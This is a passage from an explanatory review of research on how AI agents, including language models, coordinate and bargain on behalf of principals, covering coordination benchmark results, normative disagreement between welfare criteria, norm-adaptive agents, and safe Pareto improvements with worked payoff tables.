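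The overall success rate was 61%, ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the battle of the sexes, the models did no better than two players choosing at random, who would match half the time. The newest of these models came out at the end of 2025, but later models won't necessarily do better, because Cobben and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general capability and its success.

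The results depended on how a game was described. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, adding explicit payoffs to the story lowered success by 10.6 percentage points on average. Given only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and no story, the models defected about 91% of the time.

Six of the models also played with prompts that described an institution that might help them. A mediator who privately advised both players raised success from 62% to 93%, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, contracts increased the rate of crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other player to swerve often went straight. These institutions existed only in the prompts, and models may respond differently to a real mediator.

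The success rate also treats all failures alike. In the stag hunt, two players who both play safe count as a failure, just like a pair in which only one takes the risk, although the safe pair may lose much less. The choice of welfare function made little difference. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product picked the same outcomes in 90% of the stories and differed only in Chicken, because the games are symmetric, meaning both players face the same payoffs with their roles swapped. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents reach outcomes that most criteria recommend, and provides little evidence about agents whose criteria conflict.

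### Agents that follow different criteria

Stastny and colleagues studied such conflicts in their asymmetric matching game, where a match on B gives (4, 1), a match on S gives (2, 2) and a mismatch gives nothing. B has the higher sum and S has the higher minimum. The Nash product is 4 for either match, but 4.5 for a coin toss between B and S that both agents can see, which gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). All three criteria are defensible, but if one agent maximises the sum and the other the minimum, they get (0, 0), the worst result by either criterion. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

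They trained agents in four repeated games. Two of these, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were the asymmetric game above and a version of the Coin Game in which the outcome with the largest total payoff favours one player.

Some agents learned with LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Others used a form of tit-for-tat, following a policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and switching to punishment if the other agent defects. Each agent played both with the partner it had trained with (self-play) and with agents from separate training runs (cross-play).

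A single welfare function would have favoured some agents in advance, so Stastny and colleagues used a normalised score:

score = max over *w* of [*w*(result) − *w*(disagreement)] / [*w*(best) − *w*(disagreement)].

For each welfare function *w*, this measures the gain over disagreement as a share of the largest possible gain, and the score is the highest of these shares. With the sum and the minimum as the two functions, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 1, and (0, 0) scores 0. If the agents chose B or S at random, their expected payoffs would be (1.5, 0.75). That is 45% of the best sum and 37.5% of the best minimum, so the score would be 0.45. (The experiments used another inequality-averse function in place of the minimum.)

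In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, cross-play scores were slightly lower than self-play scores when both agents used the same welfare function, and much lower when they used different ones.

LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, but they settled on different matches in different runs of the asymmetric game, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate with each other. Disagreement can therefore arise even if no principal has chosen a criterion. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents punished some actions meant to follow another impartial criterion because they mistook those actions for defection.

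### Flexible agents and how others exploit them

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which can follow any criterion in a given set. It starts with one and picks again if the other agent seems to be following a different criterion from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the criteria. Suppose two agents accept both the sum and the minimum and choose again at random after each mismatch. They have an even chance of matching in each round, so they take two rounds on average to match. In the experiments with the asymmetric game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no criterion in common.

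But an agent that accepts both criteria will always end up following the minimum if its partner accepts only the minimum. A principal who expects to meet such flexible agents therefore has a reason to build one that accepts only one criterion. The following table shows the average payoffs once the agents have settled, assuming that two flexible agents settle on each criterion equally often.

| | Player 2's agent accepts both criteria | Player 2's agent accepts only the minimum |
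|---|---|---|
| Player 1's agent accepts both criteria | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1's agent accepts only the sum | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

The principals are now playing Chicken. Each gains from having a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, and both get nothing if both agents are stubborn. An agent that usually insists on its favourite criterion but sometimes gives way is harder to exploit but fails to coordinate more often. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental.

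These agents also knew each other's rewards. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it harder to tell whether its partner follows a different idea of fairness or is just seeking more reward for itself.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The principals could agree on an outcome before their agents meet. In the asymmetric game, they might agree to toss a coin between B and S, which is worth 3 to player 1 and 1.5 to player 2. But if each is confident that its own agent will prevail, player 1 expects 4 and player 2 expects 2, so both will refuse the coin toss. They can't both be right, and their agents may end up with nothing.

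In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose that principals agree to change their agents' instructions so that every principal does at least as well as it would have without the change, however the agents would have resolved the bargaining. The principals don't need to forecast how the bargaining would have gone to make this agreement.

In one example, two countries both want an empty desert that contains oil. Each country's representative decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both representatives will raise an army, and if both then demand the desert, there is a war. The countries could instead instruct their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as though it were as bad as war.

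| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Only country 1 demands it | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Only country 2 demands it | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Neither demands it | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash no longer leads to war. If each makes a demand with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know this probability, since neither is worse off in any row of the table. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, because an unarmed country facing an army would get −5.

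The argument makes two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such an action from the game doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the units and zero points of the players' payoffs.

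The same method works in the asymmetric game. The principals could tell their agents to play as usual but toss a coin between B and S after a mismatch. A match would have the same payoffs as before, and a mismatch would give (3, 1.5) instead of (0, 0).

However, the agents must still act as though a mismatch were worth nothing. If player 1's agent took the coin toss into account, it would always choose B, because B would give it 4 after a match and 3 after a mismatch, while a match on S gives only 2. By the same reasoning, player 2's agent would always choose S. They would mismatch every time, and the change would no longer be safe, because player 1 would get 3 even if its agent would otherwise have secured 4.

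Current language models may not meet the second assumption. Cobben and colleagues found that models choose differently when the description of a game changes but its structure doesn't. In their coordination games, success fell by 10.5 points when the options appeared in random order. Similarly, a model told to treat a harmless clash as a war might make more demands than it would if war were possible.

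*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes methods for making language models behave as required in one special case, when they respond to threats. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish a firm's secrets. The firm's agent could care just as much about preventing a harmless event, such as the deletion of an empty file, and respond to both threats in the same way. The blackmailer then loses nothing by threatening to delete the file instead, and the firm is better off if the blackmailer carries out that threat than if the secrets are published. This works only if the blackmailer believes the agent really cares about the file.

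Other work changes how agents make such commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) adds a renegotiation step to programs that act on behalf of the players. If the original programs would have reached an inefficient result, the new ones move to an outcome better for both players. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

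### Agreeing on which improvement to use

A game can have many safe improvements, and the principals may disagree about which to choose. After a mismatch in the asymmetric game, tossing a coin, always using B, and always using S are all safe. Player 1's principal prefers B and player 2's prefers S, so they still have their original disagreement. If they can't settle it, their agents play the original game.

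Less is at stake this time, because the choice matters only after a mismatch. If the chance of a mismatch is 10%, using B instead of S is worth 0.2 to player 1, and using S instead of B is worth 0.1 to player 2. Neither principal has to give up hope that its agent will prevail. But each would gain only 0.2 or 0.1 from accepting the other's preferred improvement, so it loses little by refusing in the hope of a better offer.

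Side payments make safe improvements possible in more games, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show. In their method, the players first choose between symbols that have no meaning of their own. A binding agreement then determines which real actions and payments follow from each combination of symbols. One of their examples is an asymmetric version of Chicken:

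| Symbols chosen | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | (−9, −9) | (−6, −9) |
| Only player 1 "dare" | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Only player 2 "dare" | (1, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Both "swerve" | (3, 3) | (3.6, 3) |

For example, if only player 2 chooses "dare", the players actually carry out the outcome worth (6, 1), and player 1 pays 4 to player 2. Player 1's payoff under the agreement is always 0.8 times its original payoff plus 1.2. This changes only the unit and zero point, so the new game is isomorphic to the original. The new payoffs are also real, so no player has to act as if a harmless outcome were disastrous.

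But player 1 gets the whole gain, and no safe improvement of this type can give player 2 any of it. The outcome worth (6, 1) already has the largest total, so player 2's payoff there must stay at 1. Player 2 has both higher and lower payoffs elsewhere, and any change of unit that kept 1 fixed and raised the higher ones would lower the payoff of −9. Player 2's payoffs therefore can't change at all. Player 2 loses nothing by agreeing, but may refuse if it cares about getting a fair share.

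Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements more common and increased the average gain. It also tended to make the choice between improvements harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.
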